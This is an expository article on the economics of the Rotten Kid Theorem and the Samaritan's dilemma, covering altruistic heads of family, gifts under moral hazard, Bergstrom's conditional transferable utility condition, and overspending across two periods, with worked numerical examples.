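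Even the fixed gift weakens his incentive, reducing the gain from hard work from 0.35 to 0.23. Chami and Fullenkamp (2002), in *The Optimal Subsidy to Private Transfers Under Moral Hazard*, prove this for a general model in which the benefactor gives before anyone knows the outcome of the recipient's work. A dollar is worth more to the recipient after a bad outcome than after a good one, so a gift he receives either way gives him less reason to fear the bad outcome, and he puts less effort into avoiding it. They add that the result is stronger if the benefactor waits until the outcome is known, because the Samaritan's dilemma then applies as well.

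Chami and Fullenkamp's model also includes the recipient's employer, who, like the giver, can't see how hard he works. When gifts make workers less careful, firms lose money, so they lower average wages and make them riskier by widening the gap between pay for good and bad results. This weakens a standard argument for subsidizing private gifts, that a gift makes both the giver and the recipient happier. If the giver puts half as much weight on the recipient's utility as on her own, that argument alone implies that the government should pay two thirds of the gift. Accounting for the employer's reaction lowers the subsidy. In their calculations, it remains positive as long as a dollar of gifts lowers the wage for bad results by no more than 50 cents, but it becomes a tax when altruism and the employer's reaction are both very strong.

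### Helping less than one would like

Gatti (2000), in *Family altruism and incentives*, finds a solution like the example's promise of partial help in a model of parents who cannot fully observe their children's circumstances. If the parents can commit to a pattern of transfers, they compensate a child for a bad outcome less than a fully informed altruist would. They may also provide no insurance and leave a fixed bequest, so that the child works harder. Gatti finds that the neutrality of transfers between generations, which Becker derived from income pooling, still holds as long as the parents give something.

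Villanueva (2002), in *Parental Altruism under Imperfect Information*, assumes that parents can see what a grown child earns, but not what wage the child could get or how hard the child works. Low earnings could then mean a low wage, or a high wage and short hours. In his model, a parent with full information would replace each dollar that a low-earning child fails to earn. But if she did this without knowing the wage, a child with a high wage could cut his hours and consume just as much, so she does better with gifts that respond only weakly to income.

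Villanueva also predicts that a parent will compensate more fully for some losses of income than for others. If the main earner in the child's household works the same hours at any wage, a fall in that person's earnings must be due to bad luck, and the parent can make up for it without encouraging anyone to work less. She has to be more careful about replacing the lost earnings of a second earner whose hours depend on the reward for working.

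In *Making Bequests Without Spoiling Children*, Kotlikoff and Razin argue that parents who know neither their children's ability nor their effort are likely to leave more to the children who earn more. In their model, altruistic parents do this to encourage their children to work, though an outsider might see favoritism or a lack of altruism. Slavík and Wiseman (2017) follow a family over time and find that parents use gifts early in life to soften a child's losses. Parents can provide better incentives later by dividing the bequest equally, so that a child with a low income doesn't get a larger share.

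All of these parents value effort only for what it does for the family's well-being. Chami (1998), in *Private Income Transfers and Market Incentives*, adds a parent who also values the child's effort in itself, as a merit good. Her child works harder than the child of a parent who is only altruistic. Chami and Fullenkamp (1997) give the example of Commodore Vanderbilt, the shipping and railroad magnate, who put his more hardworking son in charge of a trust fund for the less industrious one. The trust paid out only for "exemplary" behavior. A parent like this gets more effort by deferring less to the child's own preferences than an altruist in Becker's sense would, so the extra effort alone doesn't show that the child is better off.

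### When the head cannot see need

*Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Lagerlöf, 2002) describes a case in which secrecy helps, whereas in the examples so far it has only made the head's problem harder. The recipient chooses how much to save rather than how hard to work, but he has the same reason to leave himself poor. The donor doesn't know how badly the recipient will need help.

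Lagerlöf begins with a recipient who is rich or poor and who saves or squanders his money. The donor gives nothing to a recipient who has saved, a small amount to a rich one who has squandered his money, and a large amount to a poor one who has. If she knows whether he is rich or poor, he squanders his money in either case and she supports him. Both would prefer that he save and still get a small amount.

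If the donor doesn't know whether the recipient is rich or poor, there is an equilibrium in which only the rich man squanders his money. She then assumes that anyone with nothing left is a rich man who squandered his money, and gives him the small amount. A poor man does better to save and receive nothing. He is worse off than if she had known he was poor, but she is much better off, and the outcome is efficient when the recipient is poor.

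If the recipient is at least as likely to be poor as rich, there is also an equilibrium in which both types squander their money and get the large amount. The example therefore weakens the case for expecting waste but does not eliminate it.

In a fuller model, Lagerlöf lets savings and gifts take any value and assumes that one type of recipient values future consumption more than the other. This needier type saves more than he would if the donor knew his type, because saving convincingly shows that he will need money later. He saves the efficient amount if the donor is not very altruistic, still saves too little if she is moderately altruistic, and may save too much if she is very altruistic. The less needy type saves nothing, just as he would if she knew his type. Lagerlöf considers only donors whose altruism would cause waste under full information. He acknowledges that this favors his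 result, since hiding the recipient's type can only do harm when the outcome would otherwise have been efficient.

Lagerlöf argues that his model is relevant even to relatives who know each other well, because they gained that knowledge by watching each other's behavior. In his model, too, the donor ends up knowing exactly how needy the recipient is.

Hidden need would not necessarily make a lazy kid work harder. Saving is a convincing sign of need because the neediest recipient gains the most from it. But a kid whose need comes from a low wage finds it harder than others to earn money, so low earnings are the natural sign of his need. A kid with a good wage can then pass for a needy one by working less, as in Villanueva's model, so secrecy about wages gives him another reason to be idle.

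## The exact condition on preferences

The lazy kid gets a larger gift because each dollar helps him more when he works less. In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom worked out which preferences prevent this kind of manipulation, and called the condition "conditional transferable utility". Selfish kids behave as Becker predicted if the condition holds, but otherwise there are caring heads whose kids do better by misbehaving.

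### Transferable utility

A family's utility possibility frontier shows the highest combinations of utility that its members can reach by dividing the available money. For two kids who care only about money and have 100 between them, it is the straight line u₁ + u₂ = 100. Whoever divides the money can always take one unit of utility from kid 1 and give exactly one unit to kid 2. *A Survey of Theories of the Family* (Bergstrom, 1995) compares this kind of utility to apples or bananas, because a family can divide it among its members without losing any.

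One of his examples shows how this can fail. Two kids have $3 and can spend $2 of it on something they share, say a heater. Without the heater, each kid gets one unit of utility per dollar spent, so their utilities add up to 3. With it, they have only $1 left, but each dollar gives two units of utility if kid 1 spends it and four if kid 2 does. The new frontier has a different slope and crosses the old one where kid 1 has 1 unit and kid 2 has 2. Whether the heater is worth buying therefore depends on who is to benefit, and it is worth buying only if kid 2 is to have more than 2 units.

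Bergstrom's other example has two people with $10, who decide how much of it, Y, to spend on a shared good. Their utilities are

U₁ = x₁ + √Y and U₂ = x₂ + 3√Y

where x₁ and x₂ are what they spend on themselves. Together they get 4√Y from the shared good, and an extra dollar spent on it is worth more than a dollar until Y reaches 4. They then have $6 left, and their utilities add up to 14 however they divide it. As long as each is to have some money to spend, they can settle on the shared good first and argue about the division afterwards.

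Utility has no natural unit, so one could straighten any single downward-sloping frontier by choosing a suitable scale for each person. Bergstrom therefore requires the same scales to keep the frontier straight for every budget the family might face. For the family with the heater, scales that straighten the frontier when the family has $3 leave a kink in it when the family has $4.

### Bergstrom's condition

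Since the kids act before the head divides the money, each list of actions *a* has its own frontier. Conditional transferable utility means all these frontiers are parallel straight lines. The sets of utilities the family can reach are then nested, meaning that for any two lists of actions, one set contains the other.

Bergstrom shows that this requires utility functions of the form

Uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

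Here xᵢ is the money member *i* spends. A(a) is the utility a member gets from each unit of money spent. It may depend on everyone's actions but must be the same for all members. Bᵢ(a) is the direct effect of the actions on member *i*. It can be positive for one person and negative for another, but it can't depend on how much money that person has.

To see why this is enough, add up everyone's utility. Total spending equals family income, m(a), so the sum is

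F(a) = A(a)m(a) + B₁(a) + … + Bₙ(a)

Once the kids have acted, the head has a fixed total of utility, F(a), to divide, and she can shift it from one person to another one for one, provided that nobody's share requires negative spending. Different actions would change the total but not this rate of exchange. Each kid's utility is a normal good for her, so she gives every kid more when the total is larger. Each kid therefore does best by making F(a) as large as possible, which is also what she wants.

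F(a) takes the place of family income in the original proof. When the kids care only about money, A is 1 and every Bᵢ is 0, so F(a) is m(a).

The term A(a) makes the condition less strict than it might seem. Suppose a kid keeps a dog that makes the house so unpleasant that everyone gets a tenth less utility from each unit of money. A sibling with 50 to spend then loses five units of utility, while a sibling with 10 loses one. The richer sibling would therefore pay more to be rid of the dog, which seems realistic. If the family has 100 in total and the dog gives its owner 14 units of utility, F(a) rises from 100 to 104, so the kid will keep the dog and the head will be glad that he does.

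If the head also spends money on herself, A(a) has to apply to her spending too. The lazy kid's family does not meet this condition, because his leisure changes what a dollar is worth to him but not to her.

### Loud music

Suppose the head has set aside 100 for two kids and divides it so that they end up equally well off. Kid 1 likes to play loud music. The music is worth 6 units of money to him and is as bad for kid 2 as losing 10, however much money either of them has. A is therefore 1, B₁ is 6 and B₂ is −10 when the music is on.

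If he leaves the music off, each kid has 50. If he plays it, the total falls to 96, and the head gives him 42 and his sister 58 so that each ends up with 48. He would give up 8 units of money for music worth only 6 to him, so he leaves it off.

If the music were worth 12 to him, the total would rise to 102 and both kids would end up at 51. He would play it, and kid 2 would be glad, since her extra money would more than make up for the noise.

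The outcome doesn't depend on the head wanting equality. If she wanted kid 2 to have twice as much utility as kid 1, kid 1 would end up with 33.3 if he stayed quiet and 32 if he played music. But to work out her gifts, the head now has to know how much the music bothers kid 2 as well as the kids' incomes. If kid 2 could convince a head who wants equality that the music lowers her utility by 20 rather than 10, the head would give her 63, and her actual utility would be 53. Kid 2 would then be better off with the music than without it.

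### Changing the price of utility

Now suppose that kid 1 can halve the utility kid 2 gets from each unit of money, perhaps by spreading a rumor that drives away the friends she would have gone out with. The head again has 100 to divide, but she now has to give kid 2 two units of money, instead of one, to raise kid 2's utility by one unit. The price of kid 2's utility has doubled, while the price of kid 1's is still 1.

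The frontier changes from u₁ + u₂ = 100 to u₁ + 2u₂ = 100. The family could already reach every combination on the new line, but kid 1 may still gain from the rumor, depending on what kind of head the family has.

| What the head maximizes | Kid 1's utility before | Kid 1's utility after | Kid 2's utility after | Money for kid 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √u₁ + √u₂ | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
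| ln u₁ + ln u₂ | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| The lower of u₁ and u₂ | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The head in the top row cares about kid 2, but she still moves money to kid 1, who did the harm. If she kept giving both kids 50, kid 2's utility would be 25, and an extra unit of it would be worth more to her than an extra unit of kid 1's. But each unit of money would raise kid 2's utility by only half a unit. Spending a little more on kid 2 would therefore add about 0.05 per unit of money to the head's own utility, while spending it on kid 1 would add about 0.07.

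Economists would separate her response into a substitution effect and an income effect, as they do for a shopper facing a higher price. If someone gave her enough money to make her as satisfied as she was before the rumor, she would have 133.3 in all. She would then raise kid 1's utility from 50 to 88.9, because it had become the better buy. That increase is the substitution effect. Because she has only 100, she raises his utility only to 66.7. The reduction from 88.9 to 66.7 is the income effect, in her case the smaller of the two.

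For the head who maximizes the sum of logarithms, the substitution and income effects cancel. If she were compensated for the price change, she would raise kid 1's utility from 50 to 70.7, but without compensation the income effect lowers it back to 50. The head who equalizes never substitutes one kid's utility for the other's, so only the income effect remains. Becker's argument considered only the income effect, which is correct when frontiers are parallel because prices then don't change.

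Bergstrom mentions that a selfish kid may gain from an action that lowers family income if the parent then needs less money to raise his utility than to raise his sibling's. Suppose kid 1 gives up his job and takes up sailing. The family now has 54 to divide instead of 100, but each unit of money gives him twice as much utility as before. The head who maximizes the sum of the square roots of the kids' utilities gives him 36 and his sister 18, so his utility is 72 instead of 50. If he had kept his job, the head could have given him 80 and his sister 20, which both kids would have preferred, but the head would have chosen 50 each.

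Dijkstra proves that an altruist who acts last reaches her first best, whatever the exact form of her altruism, if and only if no selfish person can manipulate the price of his own payoff. The result holds for gifts of any kind, not just money.

### Why it has to work for every head

Kid 1 gains nothing from the rumor if the head equalizes the kids' utilities. Strictly, such a head isn't an altruist in Becker's sense, because she sees no benefit in making only one kid better off. But a head who minimizes 1/u₁ + 1/u₂ always values an improvement for either kid, and she would still respond to the rumor by cutting kid 1's utility from 50 to 41.4. One might therefore try to save the theorem by restricting it to heads who care enough about the worse-off kid.

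Becker's claim had no such restriction. It would also be hard to tell which families met the restriction, because all of these heads divide 100 equally when raising each kid's utility costs the same. A kid who had watched his mother's gifts for years could not tell whether she would reward or punish a rumor. Bergstrom therefore looked for preferences that make kids behave well under every head who meets Becker's conditions.

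The family with the heater shows why crossing frontiers make this impossible. Suppose kid 1 decides whether to buy the heater, and a head who maximizes ln u₁ + 2 ln u₂ then divides the remaining money. Without the heater, she gives kid 1 $1 and kid 2 $2, and their utilities are 1 and 2. With it, she has only $1 to divide. She gives kid 1 a third and kid 2 the rest, and their utilities are 0.67 and 2.67. She prefers this outcome, but kid 1 does not, so he refuses to buy the heater.

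Gugl and Leroux repeat Bergstrom's general argument, which works the same way. Whenever two frontiers cross, the crossing point is some possible head's favorite point on one of them. If the kids' actions put the family on the other frontier, she could stay at that point, but she will usually move to one she likes more. Because that move is along a frontier, it makes at least one member worse off. If that member can choose the frontier, he will choose the first, which the head likes less.

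The two frontiers in the rumor example meet only at the end where kid 2 has nothing. But if spreading the rumor also earned the family 20, the frontiers would cross where kid 1 has 80 and kid 2 has 20. A condition that covers every way actions might affect income must rule out such cases too. Other preferences can work if the kids' possible actions are more limited. Chiappori and Werning (2002) discuss this in *Comment on “Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection”* for kids who pay toward a single shared good.

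### The nightlight

Bergstrom's best-known counterexample uses Becker's example of a couple sharing a bedroom. The husband likes to read at night, but the light keeps his wife awake. He controls the family's budget, and because he loves her, he gives her plenty to spend. He also turns the light off earlier than he would if he were alone, though still later than she would like.

While the husband is out, an electrician offers to disconnect the light permanently. The wife is entirely selfish, dislikes the light, and is sure her husband would not find out why it had stopped working. According to Becker, she should still turn the electrician down. Her husband would be worse off without the light, much as if the family had lost income. Because her utility is a normal good for him, he would adjust his gifts until she was worse off too, even after counting the extra sleep.

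Becker is right if the light affects each of them by a fixed amount. Suppose they have 100 to spend, and reading adds 10 to the husband's utility and takes 6 from his wife's. If he divides the money so that they are equally well off, each has a utility of 52 with the light and 50 without it. The wife would gain 6 from a dark bedroom but lose 8 in gifts, so she sends the electrician away.

Bergstrom replies that losing the light may also change the slope of the frontier, so that the husband substitutes toward his wife's utility and she ends up better off. Suppose the husband spends most of his money on books, and the light raises the utility he gets from each unit of money from 1 to 1.5. The light leaves his wife too tired to fully enjoy what she buys, so she gets only 0.8 from each unit instead of 1. He maximizes the sum of the logarithms of their utilities, so he always divides the money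 equally.

| | Money for each | Husband's own utility | Wife's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light works | 50 | 75 | 40 |
| Light disconnected | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The wife accepts the electrician's offer. This leaves her husband worse off, even counting his concern for her, since he prefers the top row to the bottom one. But without the light, each unit of his own utility takes more money and each unit of hers takes less. This change outweighs his wish to cut back on both, so he still gives her exactly as much as before.

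Disconnecting the light is also inefficient. If it still worked and he gave her 64 of the 100, his utility would be 54 and hers 51.2, so both would be better off than in the dark. He can't get her to agree to this by promising her the 64, because he decides on his gifts last, and once the electrician had gone he would prefer to give her 50.

In *Reevaluating the Rotten Kid Theorem*, Da Silva (2024) simulated the nightlight example with cognitive biases influencing the couple's decisions. Over 1,000 iterations, the husband's contributions fell on average, and the biases had unpredictable effects on both spouses' utilities. Da Silva concludes that selfish people with such biases may not act to increase the family's welfare. That may well be true, but a wife without any biases can also have good reason to let the electrician in.

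### How different the members can be

Conditional transferable utility limits how much the kids can differ, though not how selfish they can be. If anyone's action changes what money is worth to one family member, it must change it in the same proportion for the others. When money buys many different things, this restricts what people spend it on.

If a family buys only private goods, prices never change, and nobody's actions affect how much others enjoy their purchases, preferences need no restriction. Money can then be treated as a single good that each person spends as he likes. According to Bergstrom's survey, if prices do change, family members must all spend an additional dollar in the same way, though they can spend the rest of their money differently. One kid may need $200 a month for medicine and another $200 for train fares, but if one spends 40 cents of each further dollar on food,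 the other must too. Otherwise a rise in the price of food would reduce the value of a dollar more for one kid than for the other.

Although economists had relied on transferable utility for decades, nobody had fully worked out what it implied for a family that buys many private and shared goods. Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, did so. They fix the shared goods X and the prices *p* of the private ones, and ask how much utility member *i* can get from a budget ρᵢ that he spends on himself as he pleases. Utility is transferable if and only if the answer has the form

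Vᵢ = α(X, p)ρᵢ + βᵢ(X, p)

where α is the same for every member. This is Bergstrom's formula with many goods, and with the shared goods in the place of the kids' actions.

Chiappori and Gugl apply their result to a standard model of spending, in which each person buys a minimum amount of every good and divides the rest of his money among the goods in fixed proportions. Anyone who spends like this could belong to a family with transferable utility, but many of the numbers that describe his spending would have to be the same for every other member. They conclude that the main drawback of assuming transferable utility is that it limits how much members of the group can differ. This seems a serious drawback for a theorem about families, since the members it covers may include a teenager and a grandmother.

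This claim can at least be checked, using a test that Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock devised in *Is utility transferable?* (2012). The test uses records of what households buy and does not assume any particular formula for utility.

### Almost transferable utility

Bergstrom's formula also implies that, once everyone has acted, an extra dollar adds A(a) to a kid's utility whether he is rich or poor. Many parents would reject this. They may believe that a dollar does more good for the kid who has less. The same issue arises when economists model a national government as the head and regional governments as its kids. Gugl and Leroux point out that such a government may want to consider that money does more for a poor region than for a rich one.

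Gugl's *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?* (2007) introduced a weaker condition, "almost transferable utility", that allows for this. Let vᵢ stand for Bergstrom's expression, A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a). A kid's utility, as the head measures it, can be any increasing function of vᵢ whose slope never increases, such as its square root. The choice of function affects only how the head compares kids. Each kid's own choices stay the same, because whatever raises vᵢ also raises any increasing function of it.

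The frontiers now have the form

g₁(u₁) + … + gₙ(uₙ) = F(a)

where each function gᵢ undoes the flattening. If uᵢ is the square root of vᵢ, for example, gᵢ squares it. The frontiers are curved, but they still never cross, because the single number F(a) determines how far out each one lies.

On a curved frontier, however, the prices of the kids' utilities change as the family gets richer. The more money a kid has, the more it takes to raise his utility further, and this amount may grow faster for one kid than for another. The kids' utilities being normal goods is then no longer enough, because normality describes only what the head does with more money when prices stay the same.

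Gugl and Leroux (2015) therefore also assume that the head treats the kids' utilities as Hicksian substitutes. This means that if one kid's utility becomes more expensive, and the head receives just enough extra money to stay as satisfied as before, she raises the utility of every other kid. Gugl and Leroux prove that kids behave well under such a head if and only if they have almost transferable utility.

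The assumption matters only when at least three people share the money. With two, if the head buys less utility for one person, she has to buy more for the other to stay as satisfied as before. With three, two of whom are twins, she might think of the twins as a pair. If one twin's utility became more expensive, she might buy less for both twins and spend more on their brother. The other twin could then be worse off when the family became richer, and would have a reason to keep it poor.

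Many heads meet the assumption, which holds whenever the head's utility is a sum of strictly concave terms, one for each member. Both the square-root head and the logarithmic head are of this type. Such a head can keep a kid from playing loud music even if the kids' utilities flatten out at different rates. Suppose kid 1's utility is v₁ to the power ⅔ and kid 2's is the square root of v₂. (*Share the Gain, Share the Pain?* (Gugl and Leroux, 2009) uses functions with the same frontier in an example.) A head who maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these utilities divides any total between v₁ and v₂ in the ratio of 4 to 3. If kid 1 stays quiet, the total is 100 and v₁ is 57.1. If he plays his music, the total is 96 and v₁ is 54.9, so he stays quiet.

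But the square-root head in the rumor example also meets the assumption, and she still rewards the kid who spread the rumor. No change in how she measures utility would make the theorem apply to that family, because the rumor changes the value of money only for kid 2. Gugl and Leroux's result does greatly widen the range of utility functions that the theorem covers, as they say, but those functions represent exactly the preferences that Bergstrom had already allowed, so the kids must still be as alike as before.

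Gugl and Leroux acknowledged in 2009 that almost transferable utility may seem rare in practice, and that readers could take this as a reason to prefer a different rule for dividing the family's money. A head could divide every gain in utility equally, regardless of how much money it takes to raise each kid's utility. Everyone's gain would then be the same, so each kid would want it to be as large as possible, whatever the kids' preferences. This is why the rumor brings no benefit when the head equalizes. But she has to measure gains from some starting point. If she starts from the utility each kid could reach on his own, a kid can get more by raising that level, and he may put effort into that instead of into helping the family.

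## Kids who choose when to spend

Becker's model has a single period, so a kid can make himself needier only by earning less. Over two periods he can do so more easily by earning as much as before, spending it all early, and relying on the head to support him later.

### Spending early

Suppose the kid has 100 in the first period and nothing in the second. The head has 100 in the second period, when she consumes and makes her gift. Savings earn no interest. If the kid consumes c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, his utility is

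ln c₁ + ln c₂

and the head's is ln x₀ plus the kid's utility.

If the kid saves *s*, the two of them have 100 + *s* in the second period, and the head splits it equally. Her gift is therefore 50 − *s*/2, and each dollar he saves leaves him only 50 cents better off later. He chooses *s* to maximize

ln(100 − s) + ln(50 + s/2)

The slope of this expression is −1/(100 − s) + 1/(100 + s), which is zero when *s* is zero and negative when *s* is positive, so he saves nothing. He consumes 100 and then 50, and leaves the head with 50.

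| | Kid saves | Gift | Kid consumes first | Kid consumes later | Head consumes | Kid's utility | Head's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 7.82 | 12.43 |
| Head gives after seeing savings | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 8.52 | 12.43 |
| Gift fixed at 50 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 8.63 | 12.55 |
| Gift fixed at 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 8.40 | 12.60 |

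The last row is the head's first best, with 66.7 for each of the three amounts. The kid prefers overspending to this outcome. If the gift stayed at 50 whatever he saved, he would spend 75 in each period and be better off without the head giving any more. She would be better off too, because she cares about him. They can't reach this outcome while she decides last, because she would reduce the gift if he saved. If he saved 25, she would give him only 37.5, and his utility would be 8.45, which is lower than if he overspent.

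The head gains nothing by giving. Without a gift, the kid would consume 50 in each period and she would consume 100. With the gift, he consumes 100 in one period and 50 in the other, and she consumes 50. Either way, the three amounts are 100, 50 and 50, and she weights them equally.

The kid's choice doesn't reduce anyone's earnings, so the family has 200 to spend over the two periods whatever he does. Family income is as high as it can be, but the family spends too much of it early.

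The kid's preferences also violate Bergstrom's condition of conditional transferable utility. Measuring his utility by c₁ × c₂ leaves the ranking of his options unchanged. A unit of money in the second period then adds c₁ to his utility if he receives it, or 1 to the head's own consumption if she keeps it. By spending more early, he raises the value of later money to himself but not to her. He could not do this if later money were worth the same to him no matter how much he had or had already spent.

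### How much the head cares

The kid gains from overspending only if the head cares enough about him to support him afterward. Lagerlöf calculates how much is enough when utilities are logarithmic, as in this example. Suppose the head gives the kid's utility a weight of one third instead of one. If he has saved nothing, she gives him 25. He then consumes 100 and 25, which he likes exactly as much as 50 and 50. With any smaller weight, he saves half his money for later, the head keeps her 100, and the outcome is efficient. With a slightly larger weight, he saves nothing and she ends up with less than 75, so a small increase in her concern for him makes her much worse off.

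Very strong altruism can also lead to an efficient outcome if the kid is impatient. Suppose he gives later consumption half the weight of early consumption, and the head gives his utility twice the weight of her own consumption. She still gives 50 to a kid with no savings. She doesn't want him to save, and he wouldn't save even if the gift were fixed, because he would want to divide his 150 into 100 now and 50 later. The prospect of a rescue therefore no longer distorts his choice.

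### When the concern is mutual

Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, showed that when two agents have "overlapping" concerns, such as relatives who care about each other, one may free ride on the other's concern, with an inefficient result. Perozek (2005), in *Escaping the Samaritan's Dilemma*, quotes their definition of a free rider as someone whose "strategic behavior induces others to contribute more to his welfare" than they would have chosen if they could commit themselves. The kid in the example fits this definition, because the head gives 50 but would have committed to a gift of 33.3.

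A kid who cares somewhat about the head saves more, but still too little. If he gave her consumption half the weight of his own, he would save 20, and the three amounts would be 80, 60 and 60. He would save the full 33.3 only if he gave her consumption the same weight as his own.

The outcome can also depend on what the kid and the head expect of each other. In *Blast from the past*, Barczyk and Kredler (2021) describe Lindbeck and Weibull's finding that there can be both a "virtuous" and a "rotten" equilibrium when a parent and child choose their savings simultaneously. Suppose a selfish kid starts with 125, the head starts with 100, and neither has later income. In the virtuous equilibrium, the kid saves 62.5, the head saves 50, and she gives him nothing. In the rotten one, he saves only 35 because he expects help, and she saves 55 because she expects to give it. She then gives him 10,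 which leaves each with 45 in the second period.

Neither the kid nor the head can gain by changing only their own savings. If the head has saved 50, her help is too small to be worth waiting for, but if she has saved 55, it is just large enough. The kid prefers the rotten equilibrium and the head prefers the virtuous one.

Lindbeck and Weibull briefly discuss compulsory social security as a remedy. In the first example, a law that made the kid save 33.3 would achieve the head's first best. But it would lower the kid's utility from 8.52 to 8.40, giving him reason to oppose it. To make both of them better off, the law would also have to secure him a larger gift than the head would choose after seeing his savings. Forced saving may have other drawbacks. Glazer and Kondo (2012), in *Governmental Transfers and Altruistic Private Transfers*, mention a model by the economist Homburg in which it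 raises savings but leads people to work less.

Lindbeck and Weibull say the two agents could be relatives, a welfare office and its client, or two units of one organization. They connect the last case to what the economist János Kornai called a "soft budget constraint", which an organization has when it can overspend because it expects someone else to cover the loss.

### Giving late or giving early

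The kid in these examples decides only how to spread his spending over time. *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Bruce and Waldman, 1990) adds the kind of decision that Becker had studied. In the first of two periods, the kid takes an action that affects the family's income and also decides how much to save. The parent can give in either period.

If the parent gives in the second period, the kid chooses the action that maximizes family income, as Becker predicted. But he saves too little, for the reason given in the first example. Bruce and Waldman, as quoted by Lagerlöf, conclude that rotten kids "act rotten in at least one dimension".

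If the parent instead gives everything in the first period, the kid has no later gift to influence, so he spreads his spending efficiently. But he also has no reason to care what his actions cost the parent, and Dijkstra shows that he then maximizes his own income rather than the family's.

Both effects appear if the head can give from her 100 in either period, although she still consumes only in the second. An early gift has to be large enough for the kid to stop relying on her. If she gave him 33.3 at the start, hoping he would consume 66.7 in each period, he would instead spend 100 and keep 33.3, and she would then top him up to 50. He does better on his own only if the early gift is more than about 41.4. With 42, for instance, he consumes 71 in each period and she keeps 58. Both are better off than when she gives late, and her utility of 12.59 is close to that of her first best.

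Suppose the kid can also use the head's van for a job that earns him 10 in the first period but causes 20 in damage, which she pays for in the second. With the money from the job, an early gift of 32 is now enough to keep him from relying on her later.

| | Does he take the job? | Kid consumes first | Kid consumes later | Head consumes | Kid's utility | Head's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
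| Head gives late | No | 100 | 50 | 50 | 8.52 | 12.43 |
| Head gives 32 early | Yes | 71 | 71 | 48 | 8.53 | 12.40 |
| Head's first best | No | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 8.40 | 12.60 |

When the head gives late, taking the job would lower family income to 190. The best the kid could then do is consume 95 and 47.5, so he turns the job down. When she gives early, he takes it, because he keeps the 10 and she pays for the damage to the van.

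The head can't easily combine the advantages of early and late gifts. Her late gift is half the difference between her money and the kid's savings. It shrinks when he costs her money, which protects the van, but it also shrinks when he saves, so he doesn't save.

In this case she does slightly better by giving late. If the damage were 15 instead of 20, the job would still lower family income, but she would prefer to give early, which would leave her with 53 and a utility of 12.50. In either case she falls short of her first best. Perozek says that Bruce and Waldman's results imply that an altruist who cannot commit to her later gifts is always worse off than one who can.

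### A small gift at the right time

Barczyk and Kredler think Bruce and Waldman's analysis of early giving may be incomplete, because it assumes that the kid's savings change smoothly with his wealth, when in fact they can jump. A kid who is a little too poor to manage alone saves little and waits for help, while one who is slightly richer saves much more and needs none.

A parent can take advantage of this with what Barczyk and Kredler call a "shot to autarky", an early gift that makes the kid self-sufficient. The gift of 42 was an example, but a much smaller gift may be enough for a richer kid. Suppose the parent has 100 in each period, which she consumes or gives away at once, and the kid starts with 240. If she gives him nothing in the first period, he spends 170 and saves 70, and she gives him 15 in the second. If she gives him 2 in the first period, he prefers to consume 121 in each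 period and she doesn't have to give him anything later, which leaves both of them better off.

Economists had usually assumed that a parent who couldn't commit would give early only to a child too poor to save, who would spend the money at once. Barczyk and Kredler show that an early gift can also lead the child to consume less now than he would have without it. The gift has this effect in their model because there is no third period. In a relationship with no fixed end, the child could spend the gift and ask again. A parent who expects this may withhold the early gift, a problem they call the "Prodigal-Son Dilemma".

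### Guarantees and pensions

A head who cannot refuse help later may still be able to guarantee a minimum amount. As Glazer and Kondo report, Bruce and Waldman show that such a guarantee can reduce the problem, and that a government can achieve the same effect by taxing parents and paying their children.

In the first example, with no van, a guaranteed 42 in the second period has the same effect as an early gift of 42. A guarantee of 30 would change nothing, because the kid would still spend 100 and the head would add 20 to bring him up to 50.

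Bruce and Waldman worked out what overspending implies for Ricardian equivalence, the neutrality that Becker derived from income pooling. The same example shows how it can fail. If the government taxes the head by 30 in the second period and gives the money to the kid, she cuts her own gift from 50 to 20, and everyone consumes what they did before. If the government transfers 42, she could offset this too by giving only 8. But the kid now prefers to save, so the head gives nothing and both are better off. The policy has a real effect even though it transfers less than the 50 she had been giving.

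Glazer and Kondo's own model has two recipients, which makes the waste worse. Suppose two kids each start with 100 and the head has 100 in the second period. Like the lazy siblings, each kid keeps only a third of anything he saves, so both spend everything in the first period. The head and the two kids then have 33.3 each in the second.

If the government takes 50 from the head and pays each kid 25, each kid saves 37.5 and consumes 62.5 in each period. The head keeps 50 instead of 33.3, and the kids gain too. This is partly because she can't transfer one kid's pension to the other, so a kid who overspends gets less at his sibling's expense.

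### Paying the school directly

A parent can also give things that the kid can't spend early. Bruce and Waldman (1991) argued in *Transfers in Kind* that such gifts can be efficient even if the parent doesn't want to overrule the kid's tastes.

Suppose the kid has 50 in the first period, and the head has 100 that she can give in either period. If she gives him nothing early, he spends his 50, and they have 50 each in the second period. He could take a course that costs 10 and raises his later earnings by 12. Saving earns no interest, so the course is a better investment, but he doesn't take it because he would pay the full 10 and keep only 6 of the 12 after she adjusted her gift.

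If she gives him 10 in cash for the course, he spends it on something else. She later has 90 and he has nothing, so they end up with 45 each. He consumes 60 early and 45 later, which he prefers to the 50 and 51 he would have had by taking the course. She could get him to enroll by giving him 24 in cash, but he would then consume so much early that she would be worse off than with no early gift.

If she pays the school directly, he still has his own 50 to spend in the first period. In the second period they have 102 between them, so each consumes 51. Both are better off than with no early gift.

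This head has no special preference for education. She values the kid's consumption in each period exactly as he does, and pays the school instead of giving him cash only because he would use the cash in a way that left him more dependent on her. Pollak argued in 1988 that parents tie their gifts to particular uses only if they care directly about what their children consume. Perozek argues that this is true for a single period but not when children can influence later gifts.

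The parents in Pollak's example, who pay for college but not for a Mercedes, may therefore be less paternalistic than they look, because a degree, unlike a Mercedes, is likely to make their child less needy later. A paternalistic parent, who thinks education is good for her child whatever he wants, would make the same choice, so paying tuition does not by itself show whether a parent is paternalistic.

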